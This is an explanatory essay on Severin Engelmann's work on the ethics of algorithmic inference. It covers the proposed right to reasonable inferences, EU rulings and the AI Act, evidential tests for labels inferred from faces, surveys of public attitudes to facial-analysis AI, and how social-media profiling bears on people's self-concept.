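# Severin Engelmann on the Ethics of Algorithmic Inference and the Classification of Persons

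## The question, and the proposed right to reasonable inferences

Severin Engelmann is an ethicist of digital systems who studies how software sorts people into categories and what could justify it. Throughout this work, Engelmann asks when an automated system may conclude something about a person that the person has not said.

In lending, for example, a customer might order goods from an online shop and ask to pay later. The shop has no bank statements, but its servers have logged the make of the customer's phone and the customer's email provider. It uses these to estimate the risk that the customer will never pay. Berg, Burg and colleagues (2020), in *On the Rise of FinTechs*, studied the traces people leave by visiting or registering on a website. They found that a few simple variables of this kind carried as much information about default as a credit bureau's score, and that combining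 the two predicted default better than using either alone.

The shop's estimate is an *inference*, a new statement about a person that a system derives from data it already holds. The customer typed in an email address but never claimed to be a bad risk. If the shop then files the customer under "not creditworthy", it has made a *classification*, which assigns a person to a category. Creditworthiness is the *construct*, the attribute the shop wants to infer. It is a latent trait, which nobody can observe directly, so the shop uses phone and email host as a *proxy*, data that stand in for it. To build the model, the shop needs data on past customers, and it treats the record of who paid as the *ground truth*, the labels that count as correct in training and testing. Those labels record missed payments, but a missed payment doesn't always mean that a customer is unreliable, since some people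 don't pay because their parcel never came.

European law protects *sensitive data*, such as data about health, religion, ethnic origin and sexual orientation, more strictly than other data. A person's email host is not sensitive data, but a system can draw sensitive conclusions from data that look harmless, and this causes much of the legal difficulty.

Engelmann's background is in the philosophy of technology and computer science. He earned his doctorate at the Technical University of Munich (TUM) under Jens Grossklags, who leads its Cyber Trust group and co-authored all seven papers in the dissertation. Chiara Ullstein worked with both of them on studies of what people think AI should infer from faces. According to his TUM staff page, *Severin Engelmann, Ph.D*, he became a postdoctoral fellow in the Digital Life Initiative at Cornell Tech in New York on 1 September 2023 and kept a guest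 affiliation in Munich. He wrote *Countering Privacy Nihilism* (2025) with Helen Nissenbaum, the privacy theorist known for contextual integrity (roughly, the view that privacy means information flowing as its social context requires).

### Three levels of classification

In his dissertation, *Understanding the Legitimacy of Digital Socio-Technical Classification Systems* (2023), Engelmann asks what makes such systems legitimate, meaning whether those who classify people can justify the classification, and their authority to make it, to the people it affects. He examines legitimacy at three levels. The first is the whole system, including its technology, its laws and its operator's aims, which he studies through China's social credit system. The second is the procedure by which a social media platform infers from clicks that a user is "interested in politics". The third is the single classification,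 such as the conclusion that a face looks trustworthy.

Engelmann claims that classifying is normative on every level, meaning that it depends on judgments about what ought to count as well as on measurement. Someone decides what a category means, and what kind of evidence, and how much of it, is enough to put a person in it. The shop has to decide how late a payment must be to count as a default and at what predicted risk it will turn a customer away, and more data won't settle either question. Designers argue about such things early on, but once the system is running, people forget the argument and the category starts to look like a fact of nature. Engelmann takes this point from the classification scholars Bowker and Star.

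A lender can defend its predictions of missed payments by checking them against what customers later do. That defence is much weaker for a judgment such as "trustworthy". Even when outcomes can be checked, there is more than one way to measure whether predictions are fair. Engelmann's example is COMPAS, an American tool that scored defendants for their risk of reoffending. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica showed that it wrongly marked people of colour as high-risk about twice as often as white people. The developer defended the same scores as fair by another statistical measure. A system generally cannot satisfy both measures, so whoever builds it has to choose between them, which is a moral decision even if it looks technical.

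### The gap in data protection law

In *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019), Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute examined the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. They concluded that it regulates the data that go into a system far better than the inferences that come out. People have rights to see, correct and delete their data and to object to its use, but these rights are weaker for inferences, which Wachter and Mittelstadt call "economy class" personal data. A company's interest in its trade secrets or intellectual property weighs against those rights.

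Wachter and Mittelstadt trace much of this to the EU's Court of Justice. In *Nowak* (2017), a case about access to an exam script, the Court treated the answers and the examiner's comments as the candidate's personal data. But the right of correction applies to the completeness of the script, for example if pages are missing, and not to the examiner's judgment. They think this is sensible for exams, where a candidate can appeal to someone else, but a customer scored by a private company often has nobody to appeal to.

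Article 22 of the GDPR already provides a right to contest automated decisions. They expect this right to be ineffective in practice. To win a challenge, a person has to show that the decision-maker broke a rule, and outside areas such as discrimination law, few rules govern how private companies may evaluate people. Explanations don't solve this problem. A bank can list every variable it used, from income to postcode, but when it concludes that an applicant is "not a reliable borrower", nobody can yet verify or refute that.

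A company can build a profile from anonymised data or from other people's data, and individuals have almost no control over the profile until the company applies it to them. Even then they gain no rights over the model. Wachter and Mittelstadt compare this to a patient who tells a doctor her height in centimetres. The height is her personal data, but that doesn't give her the right to rectify the metric system. Likewise, they think the law should not let one person rewrite a model that assesses everybody. They want the company to justify its use of the model.

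### What the right would require

The proposed right covers only *high-risk inferences*. An inference is high-risk if it invades privacy or damages reputation, or is likely to. It is also high-risk if it is hard to verify, because it is a prediction or an opinion, and someone uses it for a decision with legal or similarly significant effects. The right would apply even if a human took part in the decision. In one passage the authors join these two conditions with "and", which would make the right much narrower. Later they say that either condition should be enough, that requiring both is probably too strict, and that the matter should stay open to debate.

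Before using such inferences at scale, a company would have to justify them on three points:

1. why these data are an acceptable basis for drawing an inference at all;
2. why the inference is relevant and acceptable for this purpose or this kind of decision;
3. whether the data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable.

The finding by Berg and colleagues supports the online shop on the third point but has little bearing on the other two. A phone's make may predict default because it correlates with income, and a person might accept a lender asking about income but still object to one inferring it from their phone. Under the proposal, accuracy alone cannot justify an inference, and this is probably the proposal's most important feature.

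The authors want some outside review, so that companies do not weigh the harm against the benefit by themselves. At a minimum, companies would have to disclose what they mean to infer, how far they rely on proxies for sensitive attributes, and any link that would surprise people, such as judging credit by clicking behaviour. A German provision that took effect in 2010, and is no longer in force, set a precedent. It required anyone who scored credit to use scientifically sound methods and relevant, lawfully obtained data, and it forbade scores based on a person's address alone.

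Afterwards, a person could contest the inference itself. Wachter and Mittelstadt distinguish verifiable inferences from unverifiable ones. "Jessie is a homeowner" is verifiable, so Jessie can send proof and expect a correction. If the inference is unverifiable, such as "Jade will default on a loan in the next five years", Jade can argue that the data were irrelevant or incomplete and can supply more, but the company may listen and still keep its view. They chose this deliberately, to leave private decision-makers their freedom. As a result, for the inferences where people most need help, the right gives them a hearing and published reasons to argue with, but does not guarantee a result.

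### Objections

The authors take trade secrets more seriously than any other obstacle. The EU's 2016 Trade Secrets Directive defines a secret so broadly that customer profiles and forecasts of a customer's creditworthiness can fall under it. A company could therefore respond to a demand for reasons by citing the directive. The authors reply that the right would require a company to justify how it uses a model, not to disclose the model itself, and that the company could give this justification to a regulator. They also reject the stronger remedy of letting people stop models from being built. But they concede that nobody knows how a conflict between the two bodies of law would be resolved.

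Another worry is that justifying inferences in advance takes staff and time, and the cost could fall on people the new methods might help. Engelmann cites an estimate that 2.5 billion people have no financial history. For them, a score based on digital traces may be the only way to get a loan. The proposal limits the burden by covering only high-risk inferences and by requiring justification only before wide deployment, so companies can still experiment. The justification could also form part of the impact assessments that the GDPR already requires for risky processing. These points do not show that the benefits exceed the costs, and the article contains no estimate of either.

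The hardest objection is that "reasonable" is vague. Two of the three points depend on whether something is "normatively acceptable", and a company and its customer will often disagree about that. Wachter and Mittelstadt do say that a practice isn't justified just because people have come to expect it. Beyond this, they offer a preliminary list of things to disclose and leave the standard to be debated sector by sector. One can defend that as modesty, since health and advertising hardly need the same rule, but a regulator would still have to decide the first case without a settled standard.

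### How far EU law has gone since

The Court of Justice has moved some way towards the proposal in three rulings. Case C-184/20 (2022) concerned a Lithuanian anti-corruption law that required officials' declarations of interests, including the name of a spouse or partner, to be published online. A partner's name can reveal sexual orientation, and the Court held that the stricter protection for sensitive data also covers data that reveal sensitive information only by deduction.

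Case C-634/21 (2023) dealt with SCHUFA, the German credit agency. Before the ruling, an agency could argue that it only calculated the score and that the bank made the decision, while the bank could not explain the score. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it, in which case Article 22 binds the agency.

In Case C-203/22 (2025), an Austrian customer could not get a mobile phone contract costing about ten euros a month because she had failed an automated credit check. The Court held that a person in this position can demand an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied, and that a formula alone is not enough. If a company claims trade secrets, it must show the disputed information to the authority or court, which then weighs the interests. This answers much of the secrecy objection, but the right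 is still only to an explanation after the decision.

The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, goes further for a few inferences and bans them. The bans have applied since February 2025:

- Social scoring: nobody may rate people over time on their behaviour or personal characteristics if the score leads to bad treatment in an unrelated context, or to treatment out of proportion to the behaviour.
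- Emotion inference: employers and schools may not use AI to infer emotions, except for medical or safety reasons.
- Biometric categorisation: nobody may use biometric data to sort individuals by inferred race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation, with an exception for some handling of lawfully acquired datasets.

The last list omits trustworthiness and intelligence, two of the stranger traits that developers have tried to infer from faces. The Act classes credit scoring as "high-risk", so providers must meet requirements on data quality, documentation and accuracy before they sell a system. These requirements come closest to the advance justification that Wachter and Mittelstadt wanted, though they mostly concern reliability. In June 2026 Parliament approved amendments that keep the Act's main provisions and ban "nudifier"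 apps, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026).

Data protection law may change. As Rijo explains in *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (2026), the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to amend the GDPR, the cookie rules and other digital laws together to cut compliance costs for business. Tomas Rudl reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) that one proposal would have removed pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names, from the GDPR's scope. This matters for inferences because Wachter and Mittelstadt had already warned that companies could remove identities to escape their duties and keep profiling.

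The member states did not agree to it. They announced their position on 21 October 2026 in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Their position keeps the existing definition of personal data, as White notes in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. It also adds rules on pseudonymisation. According to Rudl, companies could train AI on personal data where they have a "legitimate interest", and people would keep a right to object. Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027, and the two sides can negotiate only after that. At the end of 2026 the GDPR is therefore unchanged, and it contains no general duty to show that an inference about a person is reasonable.

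It also does not say what "reasonable" would mean. In *Setting the Stage*, published the same year as the proposal, Engelmann and Grossklags (2019) called this the decisive question. They looked for an answer in whether the evidence, such as a photograph, can support the conclusion that a system draws from it.

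## Evidence and usefulness as grounds for an inference

Philosophers often separate practical reasoning, about what to do, from theoretical reasoning, about what to believe. Engelmann and Grossklags treated reasonable inference as theoretical. They took what they call an empiricist view, on which a belief should be proportional to the evidence, which alone can justify it. Whether an inference is fair or useful is then a separate question from whether it is reasonable.

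They also proposed that an inference is unreasonable if more evidence of the same type could never change it. For example, if a system draws a conclusion about a person from a photograph, and no further photograph could count against that conclusion, then the first photograph was not evidence for it.

### Two portraits

The authors tried the test on two portraits, a woman's and a man's. They uploaded both to an online demo by Clarifai, a company that makes image-recognition software, and the demo returned a list of labels for each picture. They then judged the labels, taking the single picture as the only evidence:

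- "Woman" was reasonable and correct. The authors thought that nobody could argue against it.
- "Smile", for the man, was reasonable but wrong. A face can bear a smile, but this one did not seem to.
- "Pretty", for the woman, was unreasonable. It is a judgment of taste, so no number of further pictures could prove it false.
- "Intelligence", for the woman, and "crazy", for the man, were unreasonable too. The authors called them category mistakes, because they take a physical property as evidence for a mental one. The man does not become more likely to be crazy as a system analyses more photographs of him.
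- "Indoors", for the woman's picture, was reasonable. A single object rarely settles whether a scene is indoors, but another picture of the same place could reveal a mistake.

Better training data could correct the error about the smile, but not the problem with "intelligence". A system might match its ground truth perfectly on that label and still provide no evidence of anyone's intelligence, because the ground truth only records which faces the annotators called intelligent.

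The authors call an inference *first-order* if a system can read it directly off the picture, as with "woman" or "eye". A *second-order* inference combines a selection of such readings into a new statement. Detecting a person and a basketball is first-order, while concluding that the person is interested in basketball is second-order. Most of the unreasonable labels were second-order, but so is "indoors", so being second-order does not by itself make a label unreasonable. The authors thought the inference of "intelligence" could be remedied only by changing the underlying assumption or gathering a different type of evidence. An intelligence test would be an obvious candidate.

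### Problems with the test

The authors connect revising a belief with Bayesian inference, which gives an exact rule for how evidence should change it:

odds after seeing the photograph = odds before × (probability of such a photograph if the person is intelligent ÷ probability of it if the person is not)

Unless this ratio is exactly 1 for every photograph, more photographs can shift the belief. Even a weak correlation between faces and intelligence would push the ratio slightly above or below 1. Ullstein, Engelmann and colleagues (2022), in *AI-Competent Individuals and Laypeople Tend to Oppose Facial Analysis AI*, cite a study that reports such a correlation. Kleisner, Chvátalová and Flegr (2014) found that perceived intelligence was associated with measured intelligence in men but not in women. The 2019 paper itself mentions research that found signs of depression in the photos people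 upload to Instagram. Those photos were not only portraits, but depression is a mental feature, so inferring the mental from the physical can't always be a category mistake.

Suppose some measure of the face had a correlation of 0.1 with intelligence, and both followed a bell curve. Someone who scored above average on the facial measure would then have about a 53% chance of being above average in intelligence, compared with 50% for a person nobody had photographed. More photographs would measure the face more precisely, but they would not strengthen the link between face and intelligence. The inference passes the test because the facial measure can change a belief about someone's intelligence. But 53% is no basis for labelling somebody intelligent, so the authors' verdict on the label still holds for a different reason, which is that the inference fails their other demand that belief be proportional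 to evidence.

Engelmann gives an answer of this kind in his dissertation, where he writes that only a small share of studies support judging character from faces and that the overwhelming share find such judgments invalid. Many of the supportive papers report weak correlations and do not correct for testing many links at once. (A researcher who tests twenty unrelated traits at the usual 5% threshold should expect about one false hit.) This is a good reason for doubt, but better studies could overturn it, whereas a true category mistake would have settled the question permanently.

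"Pretty" also seems easier to support with evidence if we restate it as "most viewers would call this face pretty", which researchers can check by asking viewers. Sutherland and Young (2022), in *Understanding trait impressions from faces*, note that many studies have found that people tend to agree in their impressions of faces. But the restated claim is about the viewers, and a company that wants to know whether an applicant is trustworthy has little use for the finding that the applicant looks trustworthy. Keles, Lin and Adolphs (2021), in *A Cautionary Note on Predicting Social Judgments from Faces with Deep Neural Networks*, point out that such judgments are often invalid but still bias many social decisions. Engelmann sees a slippery slope from classifying "apparent" traits to using them as actual ones.

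The inference "woman" is less secure than the 2019 paper suggests. In the group's later surveys, some participants objected that software sorts everyone into two genders and leaves out people who fit neither, and Engelmann concludes in his dissertation that no facial classification is "common sense", least of all gender. A photograph is good evidence of how a person looks but only a proxy for their gender identity, so the strength of the inference depends on which of these the label describes.

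The paper credits the woman's portrait to a website that generates faces of people who do not exist. She therefore has no intelligence for a photograph to reveal or conceal, and "woman" can only be true of how the picture looks. The authors proposed to check "indoors" by taking another photograph of the room, but there is no room to photograph. The man's portrait is by the photographer Bruce Gilden, so the argument about "crazy" doesn't have this problem.

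### What crowdworkers accepted

The researchers next surveyed the public about which inferences from faces people consider reasonable, as part of what the Technical University of Munich calls *The Reasonable Inferences Project*. For the first survey, reported in *What People Think AI Should Infer From Faces*, Engelmann, Ullstein and colleagues (2022) recruited 3,745 participants, all registered in the United States, through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They chose it partly because its workers had labelled some of the most important image datasets.

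Each participant read one of two invented scenarios. In the first, an advertising company's software analysed social media users' portraits to pick suitable product adverts. In the second, a company's software analysed applicants' photos, and the company used the results with other assessments to decide who was suitable for a job. The researchers showed no portraits because a particular face might have swayed the answers.

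They also varied the question. Participants said whether they agreed that an inference was reasonable, fair, justifiable, acceptable, responsible or appropriate, and half of them saw a dictionary definition of the word. Two scenarios, six words and a definition or none make 24 groups. Everyone rated the same eight inferences from 1 ("strongly agree") to 7 ("strongly disagree"), with 4 as neutral. Engelmann, Ullstein and colleagues (2022), in the study's *Appendix*, give the average ratings:

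| Inference | Advertising | Hiring |
|---|---|---|
| Wearing glasses | 2.03 | 3.16 |
| Gender | 2.66 | 3.82 |
| Skin colour | 2.88 | 4.19 |
| Emotion expression | 2.97 | 3.62 |
| Assertive | 4.69 | 4.89 |
| Likable | 5.04 | 5.16 |
| Intelligent | 5.25 | 5.34 |
| Trustworthy | 5.29 | 5.18 |

People disliked inferences about the four character traits almost equally in advertising and hiring. The scenario made much more difference to their ratings for glasses, gender, skin colour and emotion expression. According to the paper's abstract, people agreed with inferences such as skin colour and gender in advertising but not in hiring. The averages are less clear-cut, because in hiring the rating for gender stayed slightly on the side of agreement and only skin colour crossed the neutral point.

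A factor analysis, which looks for ratings that rise and fall together, put the character traits in one cluster and the other four inferences in another. The researchers named the clusters "second-order" and "first-order", but said that the names mainly reflect a statistical pattern. Reusing these terms is a little confusing because in 2019 a second-order inference could be reasonable, like "indoors", whereas the second-order cluster contains only traits that people rejected.

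Neither the choice of word nor the definition had a significant effect. Engelmann and colleagues take this as a sign that people have a robust concept of an acceptable inference. It could also mean that participants paid little attention to the word and reported general approval or disapproval. If people answer the same way about "fair" and "reasonable", we can't learn much from the survey about what "reasonable" in particular should mean.

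### Two kinds of justification

Participants also explained each rating in a sentence or two, producing 29,760 justifications. The researchers worked out the categories by hand and then trained a language model, RoBERTa, to sort the rest. It was 95% accurate on test comments.

Most comments fell into two types. An *evidentialist* justification defends or rejects an inference based on the evidence for it. One participant argued that intelligence is internal and comes from learning and experience, so a person's looks can't reflect it. A *pragmatist* justification is based on the good or harm the inference does, including whether it is relevant to the decision. Another participant wrote, "I don't think assertiveness makes or breaks a job applicant." Pragmatist reasons can also support an inference, as when one participant wanted the AI to assess likability as well as it could because people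 at work have to get along in teams.

When people rejected an inference about a character trait, they mostly gave evidentialist reasons. In both scenarios, more than 70% of these comments said that AI cannot tell the trait from a face. A smaller number of people accepted such an inference in hiring, and 55% of their comments said that the trait was relevant to the job, while only 22% said that AI could detect it.

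The pattern was almost the reverse for the first-order cluster. People who accepted these inferences usually said AI can tell. Those who rejected them in hiring rarely disputed this. In about half of their comments, they called the inference irrelevant, and in another 21% they said it would do harm, for example through racial discrimination.

### AI students and four countries

Ullstein and colleagues tested in 2022 whether people reject these inferences because they don't understand the technology. They compared 122 AI-competent people, mostly graduate and doctoral students in Europe who had passed a quiz on AI, with 122 laypeople from the crowdworker data, and found no significant difference between the groups on any of the eight inferences. The AI-competent group's average rating across all eight rose from 3.90 in advertising to 4.54 in hiring, and the laypeople's rose from 3.88 to 4.54.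 In a validation sample of 102 undergraduates, the average rose from 4.06 to 4.71.

The study had only about sixty people per group in each scenario, so it could easily have missed small differences, but its results don't suggest that expertise makes people much more accepting. Expertise did seem to change their reasons: the AI-competent participants raised ethical concerns and discrimination more often, while laypeople talked more about relevance. In hiring, 57% of the laypeople's arguments about character traits were that a photo was insufficient evidence, compared with 38% for the AI-competent group. Some of the AI-competent participants also asked how anyone would measure intelligence, since it has no generally accepted definition.

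Ullstein, Engelmann and colleagues (2024), in *Attitudes Toward Facial Analysis AI*, then surveyed 4,468 people in Argentina, Kenya, Japan and the United States, using samples matched to each country's population by age and gender. Their survey replaced "assertive" and "likable" with "age" and "beautiful". Respondents in all four countries again tended to reject "intelligent" (5.1 in advertising and 4.9 in hiring, pooled across countries) and "trustworthy" (5.0 and 4.8). They disagreed most over skin colour and were also divided over "beautiful", which many called subjective, as "pretty" had been described in the 2019 paper.

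The countries differed in how favourable their arguments were:

- Kenya: 53% of arguments positive, 43% negative
- United States: 42% positive, 51% negative
- Argentina: 38% positive, 55% negative
- Japan: 31% positive, 58% negative

These shares are approximate, because most of the 35,579 responses were sorted by a language model that scored 0.71 on a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect. The researchers also found a third type of justification, in which people appeal to what AI can or can't do in general and don't discuss faces as evidence. They conclude that no facial inference rests on a shared "common sense", which weakens developers' defense that their products do what people do naturally. Even if everyone did judge character from faces, that would not make the judgments valid.

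### The "legitimacy pitfall"

Engelmann calls pragmatic considerations a "legitimacy pitfall". He worries that people may accept that a face reveals nothing about intelligence and still want software to infer intelligence from one, because intelligence matters for the job. This is an easy mistake to make, but a score with no connection to intelligence doesn't help an employer learn who is intelligent.

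The survey does not show that many people reason this way. Most comments that called a character trait relevant to hiring did not mention evidence, perhaps because their writers assumed that the software works. But a company could exploit that assumption by talking only about how useful the trait would be.

A pragmatist can accept all this and still hold that evidence is not enough. Software can estimate skin colour from a decent photo, so an evidentialist has no objection to the inference, but most of us would object to an employer making it. The participants who called it irrelevant or discriminatory gave good pragmatic reasons for objecting. The proposed right to reasonable inferences would also require inferences to be relevant as well as accurate.

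The pragmatist can also ask how much evidence is enough. Engelmann and colleagues argue that the decision context has no bearing on the relationship between evidence and inference. That is true of how strongly a photograph supports a conclusion, but the context does affect how much support we should demand before acting on it. A guess that is right 53% of the time might be good enough for choosing an advert, where a mistake does almost no harm, but it would be far too weak a reason to turn down a job applicant.

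Engelmann accepts part of this reply at the end of the dissertation. He asks whether a less strict evidentialism might be acceptable, and whether that should depend on how grave the consequences are. He also thinks a duty to consider all available evidence would cause serious privacy problems, since a system would have to collect ever more data about people. He writes that digital classification can serve society when both epistemic and pragmatic considerations legitimise it, so he does allow consequences to matter. A more defensible position than excluding them altogether is that irrelevance or harm can rule out a well-supported inference, but usefulness can't make up for missing evidence.

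### What surveys can show about legitimacy

Engelmann and colleagues offer a democratic reason for asking the public. Companies and research institutes now decide largely by themselves what computers should infer from faces, and the people whose faces they analyse should at least have a voice. If a legitimate classification is one that its makers can justify to the people it affects, then it helps to know those people's objections, which the surveys report. An employer who wants to infer gender from photos can learn from the surveys that proving the software accurate won't answer the most common objection.

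Popular agreement supports an inference much less than the weight of popular objections might suggest, because people can be wrong about the evidence. Emotion is the clearest case. About two thirds of the comments in favour of inferring emotion expression said that AI can make this inference, and many of these commenters believed that the face shows what a person feels. Emotion researchers have challenged this view because expressions vary with context. In hiring, people still agreed on average with inferring emotion expression, although EU law now bans most emotion inference at work.

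Participants also judged imaginary cases, so they risked nothing, and they did not learn how often the software would be wrong. Someone who had just lost a job because of such a system might answer differently. The 2024 participants read only a neutral or promotional account of the invented company's product, and the researchers suggest repeating the study with critical information about the product.

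The samples also limit the findings. The crowdworkers answered in late 2019 and early 2020 and do not represent the American public. The AI-competent group was young and included nobody recruited from industry. The four-country study, which has better samples, confirms the opposition to inferring intelligence and trustworthiness, so that result probably isn't specific to Mechanical Turk workers.

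Even a perfect survey would measure only the views of a population, and the person in the photograph may disagree with the majority. Engelmann and Grossklags had already noted that someone might reject an inference that is both reasonable and correct. They wrote that one could argue an inference becomes reasonable only when the person it describes agrees with it.

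## Who decides what a person is classified as

Requiring a person's agreement would give people a say even over inferences that are true. This needs a defence, since people don't normally get a say over what is true of them. In *Social Media Profiling Continues to Partake in the Development of Formalistic Self-Concepts* (2022), Engelmann, Valentin Scheibe, Fiorella Battaglia and Grossklags looked for a defence in philosophical theories of personal identity. The theories they use are about how people form a self-concept, an understanding of who they are.

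### From self-concept to profile

The argument begins with three philosophers. Harry Frankfurt held that people can evaluate their own desires and want to act on some of them but not others. A woman who is trying to stop drinking may still want a beer but also want not to act on that desire. For Frankfurt, this capacity to judge her desires is what makes her a person. Charles Taylor agreed that people evaluate their desires but thought they learn to do so in conversation with others. Marya Schechtman argued that people understand their lives as a story, so no single moment defines them. The woman might see last year's drinking as a bad chapter before she changed, but other people have to be able to make sense of her story.

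Engelmann and colleagues note that these theories are all Western, and find two principles common to them. The first is that people can *justify* the essential parts of their self-concept by reflecting on them and giving reasons. The second is that people have some *control* over what those parts are.

The next premise is that platforms decide what a person's behaviour means. Suppose the woman has often clicked on beer adverts, and a platform files her under "interested in alcohol". She never told it this. It derived the label from her clicks, using its own rules about which clicks count, how many are enough and what they mean. The paper calls the result of such rules a *formalistic self-concept*, a description of a person that a platform builds by fixing the meaning of their clicks, posts and contacts. The label may be accurate in that she will probably click on the next beer advert, but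 it leaves out that she is trying to stop drinking, which may matter more to her than anything else in the profile.

Finally, the authors argue that platforms give users no usable way to understand or correct these labels, while giving advertisers detailed tools for choosing audiences by them. This is somewhat too strong, since Facebook had for years let users view and remove some of the interests it assigned to them. The claim is more accurate for the rules behind the labels, which users could not see. The authors conclude that profiling conflicts with people's ability to determine for themselves who they are, an ability many privacy laws protect as informational self-determination.

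The argument has a gap because, as the authors stress, a profile is not a self-concept. A woman whose neighbour privately thinks she drinks too much is still free to interpret her own life. A profile interferes with her self-determination only if it changes how she sees herself or how others treat her.

### Two trade-offs

The first trade-off is between privacy and an accurate profile. Suppose the woman clicked on ten beer adverts a month for eleven months, then stopped and clicked on ten videos about staying sober in the twelfth. If the platform uses data from all twelve months, beer accounts for 110 of these 120 clicks. If it uses only the last month, beer disappears from her profile. Engineers call a change like hers *concept drift*, and they often handle it with a sliding window that keeps recent data and drops older data. To choose the window's length, they must judge how much of a person's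 past should still count. Whatever length they choose, the platform can detect that she has changed only if it keeps collecting data about her.

Platforms also offer advertisers "lookalike audiences", people who resemble an advertiser's existing customers. This is less invasive because it uses data the platform already has, but it assumes that a person wants what similar people want. The woman could instead tell the platform that she has stopped drinking. That would improve the profile without more tracking, though it would also give the company a fact about her health.

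The second trade-off is between transparency and autonomy. If the woman could see her profile, she could object to it, but she might also come to believe it. After a month without a drink, she might read "interested in alcohol" and conclude that she hasn't really changed. The paper suggests this effect could be stronger if a platform repeats a label or makes it permanent. Some people might even welcome a system that interprets their lives for them.

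This counts against a simple right to know what a company has inferred, because disclosure could weaken the autonomy it is supposed to protect. But it is a weak argument for secrecy, since the platform uses the profile to choose what the woman sees. A hidden profile can therefore influence her too, and she can't dispute it. Showing her the label with its basis, such as "110 clicks on beer adverts in the past year", would probably be better. She could then read it as a fact about her past clicks rather than a judgment about what kind of person she is.

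### What social media users expect

In the summer of 2021, the authors surveyed social media users through Prolific, a website that recruits paid participants for research. They recruited 458 people from its United States pool and kept 368 after removing failed attention checks and other unusable responses. Of these, 69% were between 18 and 35. Everyone read the same scenario, which asked them to imagine a platform that draws conclusions about them and stores these in a "user data profile". They then rated statements on a seven-point scale. The table gives some of the statements in shortened form:

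| Statement | Agreed |
|---|---|
| The platform can accurately infer my interests | 89.9% |
| It can accurately infer my political stance | 80.5% |
| My profile tells an accurate story of my life since I joined | 37.9% |
| The platform should make sure my profile is accurate | 72.4% |
| It should collect as much of my data as possible to do so | 17.9% |
| It should let me access my profile | 96.6% |
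| It should let me correct errors | 90.2% |
| I am motivated to change wrong conclusions | 60.2% |
| I would compare my profile with the person I think I am | 84.1% |
| Seeing my profile would make me re-evaluate who I am | 21.5% |

On the first trade-off, most respondents wanted an accurate profile but would not give up more data to get one. On the second, they mostly denied there was a danger. Only 11.5% thought seeing their profile would make them re-evaluate their political stance, and 9.2% their religious beliefs.

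These answers are weak evidence of what would happen. Respondents never saw a profile, so they were predicting their reaction to an imaginary one, and people may not notice what influences them. The authors also ask whether respondents were overconfident. Some of the other answers fit poorly with the denial, since 34.6% said that purchases the platform expected them to make would probably influence what they bought, and 36.6% said that unfamiliar interests in their profile would probably become interests of theirs.

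One result may even point the other way. The paper reports that 53.8% disagreed that conclusions they had not known about would be meaningful to them. But the statement in the questionnaire was "these conclusions don't have meaning to me". If 53.8% disagreed with the statement as worded, a small majority thought such conclusions would have meaning.

To test the second trade-off, researchers would have to show people their profiles, perhaps with some false entries, and then compare how they describe themselves with how a group that saw no profiles does. The survey can't replace that experiment, but it does show that nearly everyone wants access. A company that withheld profiles for its users' own good would therefore be overriding their clearly stated wishes.

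The denial is also a problem for the paper's main argument. If respondents are right that a profile would not change their self-concept, the second trade-off largely disappears, but so does one of the two ways profiling could interfere with self-determination. The objection to profiling would then depend on how others treat people because of their profiles.

### Presumptuous inferences

In *Presumptuous aim attribution, conformity, and the ethics of artificial social cognition* (2019), the philosopher Owen King finds a different fault in accurate inferences. King calls an inference about what someone wants *presumptuous* if the main evidence for it is that the person has some characteristic and most people with that characteristic want that thing.

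In King's example, a student called Celina has applied for a campus job, and someone else has to choose it for her. An administrator picks selling university merchandise because he is sure a cheerful, attractive young woman will enjoy the attention. Her parents would pick the same job because they know she thrives on new experiences. Celina would have chosen it too, so both inferences are correct, but only her parents would be treating her as an individual. King thinks presumptuous reasoning like the administrator's can be objectionable even when it has the stronger evidence behind it.

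King has made the same charge against image-recognition software. Suppose the software infers from a photograph of a woman running down a street that she intends to exercise, because most people in similar pictures do. It would infer the same thing if she were running for a bus. King objects to guessing a person's intentions this way at all, whereas an evidentialist would ask how often such guesses are right.

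King also describes how a presumptuous inference can come true because a system acts on it. A customer wants a novel but has none in mind. The shop recommends one that similar customers bought, and she buys it. The shop records a correct prediction, although she didn't want that book until the shop suggested it. The shop can't detect the mistake from its data, and if this happens often, people's tastes become more alike. This is relevant to the second trade-off, because the shop has shaped what she wants without showing her a profile. A platform therefore can't always cite its successful predictions as proof that it understood its users.

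The two objections overlap for lookalike audiences but differ in other cases. King would object less to a profile that used only the woman's own history, but Engelmann and his co-authors would still object if she could not see or correct it.

### When others know better

People are often wrong about themselves. The woman's friends may have noticed that she had a drinking problem long before she did. King concedes that advice from those who know us well is among our most valuable resources as we develop, and Taylor and Schechtman also hold that other people help form a person's self-concept. For some classifications, the person's own view hardly matters. Someone who has missed six loan payments will be classed as a defaulter even if they think the label doesn't fit their life story.

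This defeats any claim that people should be able to veto how others classify them. It is a weaker objection to the more modest claim that people should be able to see the reasons for a classification and respond to them, which is closer to what Engelmann and colleagues ask of platforms. The woman's friends can tell her why they are worried and may change their minds when she replies, but she can't respond to labels that a platform hides from her.

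How much her reply should count depends on what the label describes. "Missed six payments" describes events, so a borrower can show that the record is wrong, but her understanding of herself is irrelevant. "Religious" and "conservative" depend partly on what a person believes and identifies with, so her own account is important evidence, though not always decisive. The argument from self-concept is strongest for labels of this kind. It also has some force against "dishonest", because calling someone dishonest is a judgment about her reasons as well as her conduct, and a borrower who missed payments while she was in hospital can give a reason that isn't in the payment record.

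A platform could avoid some of the criticism by claiming only what its data can support. For example, it could replace "interested in politics" with "clicks on political stories more than most users do". It would then have to keep to that narrower meaning when it sells the audience to advertisers.

### Contested concepts and natural-looking categories

Words like "honest" are also hard to turn into software because people disagree about what they mean. In 1956 the philosopher W. B. Gallie introduced the term *essentially contested concepts* for concepts such as democracy and art, whose proper meaning people continually dispute. The dispute is part of the concept and doesn't show that somebody has misunderstood the word. The profiling paper counts personal identity among these concepts. Two people can agree on every fact about a borrower and still disagree about whether she was dishonest.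 A computer needs a fixed definition, so designers have to pick one, and the system then applies it to people who never accepted it.

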